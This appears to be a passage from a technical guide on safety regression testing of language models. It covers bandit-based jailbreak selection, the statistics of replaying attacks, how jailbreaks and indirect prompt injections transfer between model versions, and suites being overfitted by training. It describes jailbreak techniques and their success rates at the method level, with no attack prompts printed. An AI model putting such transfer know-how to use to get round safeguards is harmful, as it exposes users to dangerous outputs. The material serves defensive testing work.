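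*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of attack as a gambling problem. A gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds can play the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try the others in case one is better (exploration). In Red-Bandit, the machines are ten small attack models, each trained to write prompts in one style, such as slang or role play. A separate safety model judges the target's replies, and the system uses those judgements to choose the next style.

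The researchers compared two rules for choosing. One, called ε-greedy, uses the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random style the other 10%. The other, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each style a bonus for being untested:

score = success rate so far + √2 × √(ln t / k)

Here t is the total number of attempts, k is the number that used this style, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 100 attempts, a style that has worked in 40% of 50 tries scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. A style that has worked in 20% of five tries scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the system tries it next even though it has done worse so far.

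To find out how much the choice of style mattered, Ziakas and colleagues switched off parts of the system and gave it one attempt per request against Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Random style | Style chosen by ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack models without special training** | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| **Attack models with special training** | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Choosing the style added 12.4 points when the attack models were untrained but only 2.9 when they were trained. The test set had 104 requests, so the smaller gain amounts to about three requests and could easily be due to chance. The success measure is also weak because it counted any reply without certain refusal phrases, even a useless one. The results suggest that a good choice of attack helps most when the attacks are mediocre.

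Exploring more lowered the success rate at first but sometimes raised it over more attempts. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of requests with one attempt each, while UCB, which explores more, succeeded on only 29.8%. With ten attempts per request, UCB succeeded on 93.3% and ε-greedy on 85.6%. On GPT-4o mini, however, ε-greedy did slightly better than UCB with ten attempts.

The two rules also suggested very different weaknesses in GPT-4o. ε-greedy used slang in 45.8% of its attempts, while UCB used it in 7.3% and favoured historical scenarios. A rule that mostly repeats early successes may settle on a style because of a few lucky results. A team's record can mislead the team in the same way, because testers find more failures where they look more often.

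Neither study reused its memory from an old version of a model to test a new one. Zhou and colleagues say their system can start with data from earlier campaigns, which is what a safety team would want, but their comparison doesn't show how much that helps. How well old findings predict failures in a new version is a separate question.

Neither study shows how much of the testing budget should go to new attacks. A team could start with a fifth and track how many serious failures new attacks and replays each reveal per unit of budget. If new attacks keep revealing critical failures while replays reveal almost none, the share for new attacks is too small.

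The team should also retest a few old findings near the bottom of the ranking, either by choosing them at random or by rotating through them as Kim and Porter did. Otherwise nobody will retest those findings, their estimates will never change, and the team won't learn that it ranked some of them too low. Unlike random selection, rotation limits how long any finding can wait. If 400 findings are outside the guaranteed list and the team rotates through 20 after each change, it will retest them all within 20 changes.

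## How can testers tell a regression from chance?

Chance can mislead testers in two ways. An attack that still works may fail the one time a tester replays it, and an attack that has always worked occasionally may seem to have just come back. Testers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can calculate how large it is and how many runs they need.

### Why one replay proves little

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four small open models, 20 times each. Larsen varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got mixed verdicts, such as a refusal on one run and partial or full help on another.

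Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of requests still got mixed verdicts. Larsen attributes this partly to the hardware, which can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and partly to the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 mixed verdicts came from the judge alone.

Larsen recommends up to ten runs per request when a test covers several temperatures. That is enough to learn how a model usually behaves, but it gives testers less than a 10% chance of catching an attack that works once in a hundred tries. An attacker can keep repeating such an attack until it succeeds.

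The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. If an attack works with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| True success rate | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of a success |
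|---|---|---|
| 7.63% | 92.37% | 38 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 598 |

The first rate, 7.63%, is how often one-shot persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. A tester who tried one persuasive prompt would have missed the study's clearest regression about 12 times in 13. The rate is an average over thousands of requests, so the 38 runs should use 38 requests chosen at random. Repeating one request 38 times would show only how the model responds to that request.

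### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a tester replays an attack 300 times and it never works. The true rate could still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could plausibly be. One common answer is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n runs with no success, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 3/n.

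In the invented fraud case, the attack failed in all 100 replays after the fix, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. To confirm that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 runs in which the attack never works, and to confirm that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. If the attack works once in 300 runs, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The team should choose the number of runs in advance, because testers who stop as soon as they like the result will tend to overrate the fix.

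These calculations assume independent runs. Three hundred replays at a temperature of zero may produce nearly identical replies, in which case they provide little more evidence than one replay.

### When a few successes mean that the rate has risen

If the judge is right, one harmful reply proves that the attack can work, but not that the new version is worse than the old one. When the fraud attack succeeded in none of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still have been 3%, so three successes in the next 100 might mean that nothing had changed.

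A tester can assume the two versions are equally vulnerable and calculate how often all the successes would fall on the same one by luck. With 100 runs of each version, that happens about 6% of the time if there are five successes in total, and about 3% of the time if there are six. So if the old version had no successes, the new one needs at least six for the result to meet the usual 5% standard. The 15 successes in the fraud example meet it easily, since luck would produce such a split less than once in 10,000 times.

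The team should still act on three successes, because users are exposed whether the fix has weakened or was never complete. The difference matters when the team looks for the cause, because searching the latest update for a mistake will waste time if the fix was never complete.

### Comparing two versions test by test

To compare whole versions, a team can run the same tests on both and look at the tests whose verdicts changed. If the update made no difference, a changed verdict is as likely to be a repair as a negative flip, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test measures how surprising the actual split would be. With b negative flips and c repairs, where b is larger,

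p = 2 × (chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses).

If an update made no difference, 8 negative flips and 2 repairs would be like eight heads and two tails in ten coin tosses. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, of which 45 give eight heads, 10 give nine and 1 gives ten. Doubling that total of 56 to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 2 × 56/1,024 = 0.109, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With many flips they often use an approximation instead, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to one at 25.

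In the earlier example, failures fell from 50 to 40 in 1,000 tests, with 25 negative flips and 35 repairs. The same test gives p = 0.25, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

The figures of 8 and 2 come from Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*. They studied how refusals change when a company speeds up a mixture-of-experts model by running fewer of its parts, or experts, for each token. They tested nine models on 472 harmful requests, each presented plainly and inside two jailbreaks. They used the same requests and a temperature of zero for every setting, and an automated judge labelled each reply safe or harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B on plain requests.

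| Experts per token | Attack success rate | Newly harmful | Newly safe | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 1.27% | | | |
| 6 | 1.27% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.54% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 31.57% | 147 | 4 | about 10⁻³⁸ |

The tiny p-value in the last row makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the judge measured harm correctly. The result is poor evidence that the model had become more willing to help criminals. Of the 147 replies newly judged harmful, 67 were mostly repeated text. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 93% to 3%, so the model had largely stopped working. A second automated judge found that the attack success rate rose by only 1.48 percentage points.

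A smaller change to another model, Qwen1.5-MoE, gives better evidence of a real loss. When the model used three experts instead of four, a jailbreak that told it not to refuse worked on 65.0% of requests, up from 46.6%. There were 101 negative flips and 14 repairs, and none of the newly harmful replies was mostly repeated text. The second judge found a similar rise. People who labelled a sample without knowing which setting had produced each reply also confirmed the rise, though they put it lower, at 13.6 points. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

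Comparing versions on the same tests also removes some noise. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeated the Qwen1.5-MoE test at a higher temperature, the original model's attack success rate was 53.8%, 49.6% or 39.0%, depending on the seed. A tester who used the first seed for the old version and the third for the new one could have missed a large regression. When both versions used the same seed, the rate rose by 16.5 to 17.6 points each time.

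But the McNemar test can miss changes that cancel out. On plain requests, using three experts left Qwen1.5-MoE's attack success rate at 7.63%, because 14 verdicts flipped in each direction (p = 1). Those 28 flips compare with 9 when the researchers reran the original model, so the change had still affected which attacks worked. A team should therefore look at the number of flips too.

The test also needs one verdict per finding for each version, so a team that has run each finding 100 times has to reduce those runs to a single verdict. A majority vote would hide a rise from 0 successes to 40. A better method is to set a maximum acceptable success rate for each finding in advance and count the findings that cross it.

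### False alarms across many tests

A team that tests each finding separately will get false alarms even if every test is sound. At the 5% significance level, 500 unchanged findings can yield about 25 false alarms. The number is often lower, because an attack that never works on either version can't trigger one.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how often their test gave false alarms by running seven unchanged models four times each, with the requests in a different order each time. This gave 84 comparisons with no real change to detect. Four had p-values below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance. The largest difference between two runs of the same model was 2.75 points, so a 2-point rise after an update would have been weak evidence of a real change in this setup. Few teams would need a more elaborate check, and this one requires only testing the old version again.

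False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 20 of the 500 findings have really resurfaced and the tests catch 16 of them. The other 480 can produce about 24 false alarms, so 60% of the alarms would be false.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 500 tests, a finding then needs p below 0.0001. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compares programs that sort patients by the kind of doctor they need, one program beat another on 17 cases and lost on 6, so p was 0.035. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by three, to 0.104, and the difference was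 no longer significant.

Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which is a high standard for safety testing. Under Bonferroni's correction, an attack with no successes in 100 runs on the old version would need 14 successes on the new one, instead of 6, to raise an alarm, so the team would miss many real regressions.

A third method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. To keep that share to 10% across 500 tests, a team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/500, the second with 0.10 × 2/500, and so on. The team flags every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. This suits a team that can tolerate a few false alarms because it will investigate every flagged result.

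It is often best to test at the lenient 5% level first and then rerun whatever is flagged. Rerunning 40 flagged findings 300 times each takes 12,000 runs, or $240 at 2 cents a run. The second round should remove nearly all of the 24 false alarms. It must use only new runs, because the findings were flagged partly due to unlucky results in the first round.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

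A small test that finds no significant change doesn't show that safety has held steady, because such tests rarely detect even large changes. For Qwen3-30B with four experts, the 95% interval for the change in attack success rate ran from 0 to 2.54 points, so the rate may have stayed the same or tripled.

To show that a new version is no worse, a team has to decide in advance how large a rise it would accept, then show that even the upper end of the plausible range for the rise is below that margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it gives a team a reason to collect more data, because a small sample gives a wide range that will probably cross the margin.

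Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied such a test to their proposed remedy, which keeps all the experts running for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. They set a 3-point margin and finalized their analysis plan before generating replies to 889 new requests.

| Model | Rise in attack success rate | Upper bound | Below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.56 points | 1.80 | Yes |
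| OLMoE | 0.79 points | 2.10 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.59 points | 4.37 | No |

An average across the three models would have hidden the uncertain result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without the remedy, the rises were 21.4, 10.3 and 5.8 points, so the remedy helped all three models, though it passed the stricter test on only two.

The choice of margin matters as much as the test. Qwen3-30B with four experts would pass with a 3-point margin because its interval ends at 2.54, even though its measured attack success rate had doubled. That margin may be reasonable for a jailbreak that already works half the time, but it is far too large for help with a biological weapon.

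A tight margin is practical for a fixed finding, because 300 clean runs are enough to show that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. An open finding needs far more runs. If an attack works 10% of the time on both versions, a team needs about 11,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that the rate has risen by less than one point.

### A gate that rejected an update over a missing test

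Some teams let a program decide whether to keep an update. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a guardrail that surrounds a chat model with safety instructions and rules for screening requests and replies. Another model proposes changes, and an automatic gate accepts one only if unsafe replies don't become more common, refusals of harmless requests don't rise by more than 2 points, and at least one of the two rates improves.

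One guardrail update was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. The existing guardrail had let through 1 unsafe reply in 90 tests. The updated version also let through 1, but a platform error had lost one of its results, so its rate was 1 in 89 (1.12%) instead of 1 in 90 (1.11%). The gate counted this difference as a safety regression and rejected the update. The researchers then changed the gate to compare only tests that both versions had completed, and the update passed.

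The corrected comparison still relied on a small test of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers tried the guardrail on GPT-5.3-Codex, harmful requests succeeded 5.3% of the time with the original guardrail and 10.7% after this update and one other. That increase may be partly due to chance, but the gate could not detect it because it included no tests on that model.

Even without missing results, a rule that forbids any increase will block many harmless updates, because a single verdict that changes by chance is as likely to change for the worse as for the better. Khan and colleagues later rejected another version because the number of unsafe replies from Haiku rose from 2 to 3. On a separate, previously unused set of tests, the rejected version had no unsafe replies on GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 1.9% for the version they had kept, and the two tied on Haiku. They ran that comparison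 only once, so they sensibly did not reverse their decision.

Blocking an update only when the loss is statistically significant would be worse. If five tests get worse and none improves, p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the update would pass at the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few flipped tests, a team can rerun each one a few hundred times on both versions, which should show whether the losses are real.

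### What has to stay the same

When testers compare two versions of an AI system, the judge, the attacker, the settings and the number of attempts all have to match. If they differ, more runs won't make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

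A change of judge is usually the easiest problem to fix, because the team can rescore its saved replies. Khan and colleagues found that their judge often counted a model as obeying a hidden instruction when the model had only mentioned the instruction in a summary. They corrected the judge, warned that the earlier results were no longer comparable, and used the corrected judge for every version in the next round. GPT-5.3-Codex then followed no hidden instructions with or without the guardrail, so most of the benefit the guardrail had seemed to provide was a judging error. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) also had to lower published rates after correcting the definition of success.

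A judge may make more mistakes on one version than on the other, so using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the Qwen1.5-MoE test, the model with fewer experts gave more partial answers, and the automated judge counted most of these as harmful. That helps explain why the rise was 18.4 points by the judge's labels but 13.6 by the human labels. A team should have people check some of the flipped replies before it announces a regression.

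The attacker is harder to keep constant, because testers want to use the best one available, as Franco did for Fable 5.1. They can correct for this by also running the new attacker against the old version while that version is still available. With an adaptive attack, the team also has to repeat the whole search several times, because prompts from one search are not independent. Suppose it runs three searches on each version, and every search on the new version does better. If only chance were involved, there would be 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between the versions, and two of them would put all the higher scores on one version. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.10, as Mitra notes, however large the difference is.

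Changes in settings can also look like changes in the model. For one Llama model in Larsen's study, the share of requests with mixed verdicts rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. A team that raised the temperature between retests would probably see more flips even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

The number of attempts per attack can change the conclusion. Suppose that every recorded attack has a 10% chance of working on version A, while on version B a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. With one attempt each, both versions have an attack success rate of 10%. With ten attempts each, about 65% of the attacks work at least once on version A, but still only 10% on version B. Similarly, in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single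 attempt, except at the highest temperatures, but greatly changed how success was spread across the prompts.

The study of code security, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, reached different conclusions from the same data depending on the number of attempts. The researchers collected 100 programs for each of 119 tasks from 32 models and tested whether each worked and whether it was secure. With one attempt, the security gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure, and with 50, it is the share of tasks for which a model produces a working program but never a secure one.

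| Change in the security gap | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first version to newest | −2.7 points (p = 0.49) | −10.7 points (p = 0.006) |
| Qwen, first version to middle | +0.5 points (p = 0.84) | +7.4 points (p = 0.005) |

Only the results for 50 attempts changed clearly, improving for Google and worsening for Qwen. The result for one attempt matters to a programmer who accepts the first answer, while the result for 50 attempts shows whether the model can produce secure code at all. The researchers suggest that Qwen's middle version had stopped producing any secure solutions to some tasks, and that this loss was too concentrated in those tasks to affect the average program much.

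Testers don't have to choose between the two measures if they save the result of every run. When an attack has worked s times in n runs, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is estimated by

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraud attack worked in 15 of 100 runs after it resurfaced, so someone who tried it once would have a 15% chance of success, and someone who tried it ten times would have a chance of about 82%.

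## How well do old findings predict new failures?

Regression targeting assumes that a system's past failures help predict its next ones. To test this directly, researchers would collect several hundred attacks that a developer had fixed, confirm the fixes, and count how many of the attacks worked again on the next version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists safety regression testing among the field's open problems, and the published evidence only approximates such a test. Most of it comes from replaying attacks made for one model on another, whether or not anyone had tried to fix them. Success rates in these replays range from less than 2% to 100%.

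### Old attacks that still work

The most striking success for replay comes from *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. But a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged 100% of the time in every area tested. It took about 15 minutes of effort, while two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and did slightly worse (99.6%).

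Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they used, but a rate this high leaves little doubt that the old attack still worked. They also don't know whether DeepSeek had ever tried to fix it, so a team would record this as an open finding, not a resurfaced one. The result shows that a new model can inherit a weakness in full, but not how often confirmed fixes fail. A developer that publishes its models' weights, as DeepSeek does, can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the best time for it to replay old attacks is before release.

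Attacks on xAI's Grok models may have lasted even longer. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a program that evolves attack prompts over many rounds. They noticed that attacks it had found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but they didn't systematically measure how often this happened.

Some of their other figures fit the observation. Each search starts with a batch of prompts, usually 24, that draws on known techniques and on attacks that worked earlier. The first batch succeeded on all 20 harmful requests they logged for Grok-3 Mini, and on at least half of the 24 they logged for a fast version of Grok-4.1. But they report no runs on Grok without those earlier attacks, so nobody knows how much the attacks helped there. The same small judge model decided when to stop each search and supplied the final score. If it mistook a harmless reply for a harmful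 one, the search ended and the mistake counted as a success. Its agreement with other judges was weakest on Grok-4.1.

The best measurements of replay come from a public contest in which 464 people tried to plant hidden instructions in material that AI agents read. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one of the contest's 13 models. They replayed these on all 13 and on two models that the participants hadn't attacked. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The new model was probably much safer, although some of the gap arises because participants wrote many of the attacks for the old one. A tester with this collection would still have started work on Gemini 3 Pro with more than 400 successful attacks.

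Attacks that beat strong models transferred best to other models. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. Even so, if a team collected most of its findings on a weak early version, many of them will probably be useless against a much stronger successor.

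Dziemian and colleagues also found that some attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when rerun on the same model. If an attack fails on a new version, the tester should therefore rerun it on the old version before crediting the update.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest whose results support the same conclusion. The organisers compiled a set of 4,700 successful attacks, which also worked against models that had not taken part. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

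Past success can also help testers choose among attacks. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated a large pool of jailbreaks and tried them on four small open models. They then picked the 500 prompts that had worked on the most models. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

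This advantage didn't depend on having a model from the same family among the four. When Zhang and colleagues left the Gemma family out of the selection, the success rate on Gemma 3 fell only from 97.4% to 96.8%. The one clear exception to the high rates was a variant of Llama 3, against which only 7% of the prompts succeeded. These attacks were also new, so no developer had had a chance to train against them.

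### Old attacks that stopped working

Mitra found that attacks carried over much less between four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The models range from 7 billion to 31 billion weights and came out between 2024 and 2026. For each one, a program evolved attacks that combined a general strategy, a type of harm and a way of writing the text, either plainly or in one of five codes or altered spellings. It kept the best attack for each of up to 288 combinations. Mitra ran this search three times per model, from different random starting points, and replayed each resulting set of attacks on the other three generations.

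Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the collected attacks produced harmful replies on the model that the program had searched, compared with 1.4% to 7.9% on the other generations. Gemma 4 was the hardest target for old attacks, at 1.4% to 2.8%, but a new search succeeded 12.3% of the time. A tester who only replayed old attacks would have greatly overestimated Gemma 4's safety.

The collections behind these replay rates include attacks that never worked on any model, because the program kept the best attempt for each combination even if it failed. A regression suite would store only the successes, so its replay rate could differ. Even so, at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4 (2.4 ÷ 33.7), since about a third of the Gemma 3 collection had worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the whole collection worked on Gemma 4.

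The replayed attacks also succeeded less often on Gemma 4 than plain requests with no jailbreak, which succeeded 4.6% of the time. The two sets covered different mixtures of harm, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that most of the combinations used a code or an altered spelling. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of 33 attacks on 20 open models, found that role-play attacks transfer between models far more often than attacks written in a cipher. Mitra's low rates may therefore not apply to a record of mostly ordinary-language attacks.

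The types of harm changed too:

| Attack success rate in a new search | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

Cybercrime was the worst category for three generations and then almost disappeared. Nothing in the Gemma 2 results suggested that misinformation would become a serious problem in Gemma 3.

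Every search on Gemma 3 did better than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three searches per model are too few for statistical significance. Results for single categories are even less reliable. On Gemma 4, copyright attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time in two searches and 69.4% in the other, so a team that ran only one search might have recorded copyright as either safe or the model's worst weakness.

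Mitra's first version of the paper reported much higher replay rates because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, 44% to 46% of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3, but most of those replies were harmless. The corrected version, from November 2026, counts only replies that the judge also labels harmful, which lowers the replay rates by a factor of 6 to 16. It also withdraws two claims of statistical significance that came from a programming error. The new rates depend on a small judge model. Mitra had a larger model check 46 replies that the small judge had labelled harmful, and it agreed on 34.

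### Can anything predict which answers will break?

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an update would break a particular answer. They studied six updates to open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. One possible sign was the old model's confidence in its answer, which a team could check before the new version exists.

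The score for this sign is how often the old model had been less confident about an answer that the update broke than about one that it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Across the five updates between models of similar ability, the score was 74% to 84% on one multiple-choice benchmark, but only 44% to 64% on one of the programming benchmarks.

Signs that compared the old and new models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder maths, though the best sign varied between updates. Combining several signs rarely beat using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 percentage points.

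The study measured correct answers, with no attacker and no safety tests, so any lesson for regression targeting is tentative. Refusing a request is a single decision, like choosing an option in a multiple-choice test, so signs of uncertainty in the old version may help predict new failures. If one attack still succeeds in 2 of 300 replays after a fix and another in none, it would make sense to retest the first one sooner. A harmful task that an agent carries out over many steps is more like writing a program, where the old model's confidence was a poor predictor. No sign worked everywhere, which is another reason not to trust one ranking rule for every kind of finding.

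### Why the results differ

Whether the developer had fixed the attack explains part of the disagreement. There is no sign DeepSeek had fixed the jailbreak for V3.2, and it worked perfectly on the next model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, published attack methods, which developers can train against, generally worked less well on newer models.

Fixes can't explain the Gemma results, though. Mitra created the attacks for the study, so Google had presumably never seen them. Attacks evolved on the three later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, succeeding at most 7.9% of the time, and nobody can have patched Gemma 1 against attacks that didn't exist yet. A better explanation is that the program had fitted each attack closely to one model. By contrast, the DeepSeek jailbreak worked unchanged on many requests, and Zhang and colleagues picked prompts that had beaten several models. A team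 should therefore record how many models and versions each attack has beaten, and prioritize those that have beaten several.

The answer also depends on what the team reuses from its record:

| What the team reuses | Evidence that it helps | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | 100% success on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro | At most about 7% of successful attacks survived from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 |
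| Techniques | One template worked on nine models | Attacks written in ciphers rarely carry over |
| Types of harm | Misinformation stayed a major weakness from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Cybercrime fell from 83.3% to 1.9% in the same update |

Exact prompts are best for checking a particular fix, though a failed replay reveals little about variants.

Techniques seem to keep working longer than prompts. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the techniques that worked best on coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best on other agents, so a team should record the setting along with the technique. A technique can also seem to stop working and then work again, as persuasion did on Fable 5.1.

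Old models can also help testers search for new attacks. OpenAI trained the automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) against a series of its past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Such an attacker can learn general skills from old weaknesses and then write new prompts for each new model.

Harm type is the least reliable predictor of new failures in the Gemma study. A team that planned its Gemma 4 tests around Gemma 3's two worst categories would have been right about misinformation and wrong about cybercrime. It makes sense to search a little harder where the last version was weak while still searching elsewhere.

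Old results may predict a model's overall vulnerability better than they predict its particular failures. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) estimated the attack success rates of new models from previously tested models that gave similar replies. They combined this estimate with the new model's own results on a few test prompts. With five prompts, the combined estimate was already more accurate than simply using the average for other models from the same developer.

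Results from the new model soon mattered more than the comparison with earlier models. In Helm and colleagues' best combination of the two, the comparison carried 83% of the weight when there was only one new result, but only 16% when there were 50. These weights are a rough guide because they come from a version of the analysis that counted any reply without certain refusal phrases as a success. An overall rate also doesn't show which of a team's fixes has failed.

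### When developers train on the tests

A regression suite is a convenient source of training examples. If a developer trains on it, the model may learn to refuse the recorded prompts but still comply with slightly different ones. Excellent results on the suite then provide little evidence about whether the underlying weaknesses remain.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares how accurately guardrail models classify 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Training on the public prompts could explain the drop, but the new prompts may also have been harder to classify, because they hid their purpose in context while the public ones were openly harmful.

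Testers can address this by hiding some variants from the developer. Suppose they write 40 variants of the fraud attack, give 20 to the developer and keep 20. After training, the shared variants work in 1% of attempts and the hidden ones in 14%. The model has learned the examples much better than it has learned to recognise fraud. If both rates were near 1%, the fix would deserve more trust, at least against that technique. Testers can make the check harder by holding back a whole technique. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends publishing the gap between known and new attacks alongside the main result.

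Hidden variants are no longer a fair test once a developer has changed the training in response to them, even if nobody has trained on the exact words. The team then needs new ones, which makes results harder to compare over time. This problem may be manageable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their test set without any of the original prompts, the ranking of ten models stayed almost the same, with 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order.

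### Areas that look safe because nobody tested them

If a team uses its past findings to decide where to look, it will keep returning to the same areas, and the rest will continue to look safe. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their participants spread their efforts unevenly and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Most companies' records probably have the same problem, since a team with two cybersecurity experts and no child-safety expert will record many more findings about cybersecurity than about child safety.

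Choosing tests by past success can reduce coverage. When Zhang and colleagues picked the 500 most successful prompts, 22.5% of the original harmful requests had no test. They avoided this by first taking the best prompt for each request, then filling the remaining places by success alone. The new set covered every request, and its success rate was only slightly lower (80.3% instead of 81.8%).

That method can't help with areas that are missing from the record, so some tests should be chosen at random. Suppose a team lists 20 types of harm and 15 techniques, which make 300 combinations, and its findings cover 60 of them. If it draws 15 combinations at random after each change, about 12 will have no findings. These tests can come out of the budget for new attacks. The team should also record how many attempts it has made in each area. An area with no successful attacks in 300 attempts is probably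 fairly safe against the attacks tried, while one with none in 10 could still have a success rate of 26%.

A team can also use random tests to check whether the record helps it find failures. If tests chosen from the record find three times as many failures per dollar as random ones, targeting is working for that system, but if they find about the same number, the team is gaining little from its ranking. Because published results vary so much, a team's own comparison is probably a better guide than any of them.

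### Tests that retire too early

A weakness can return after a long absence, especially in a more capable model, so a team has reason to keep a test that has passed ten times in a row, even if running it looks like a waste of money.

Running such tests less often is safer than deleting them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes keeping a fixed suite that includes past failures and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents behind the system change. This works only for changes the team knows about. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, although the model's name hadn't changed. The researchers suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but their study was small, and ordinary variation between runs could also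 explain the failure. Either way, a team that relies on somebody else's model should schedule some reruns by date.

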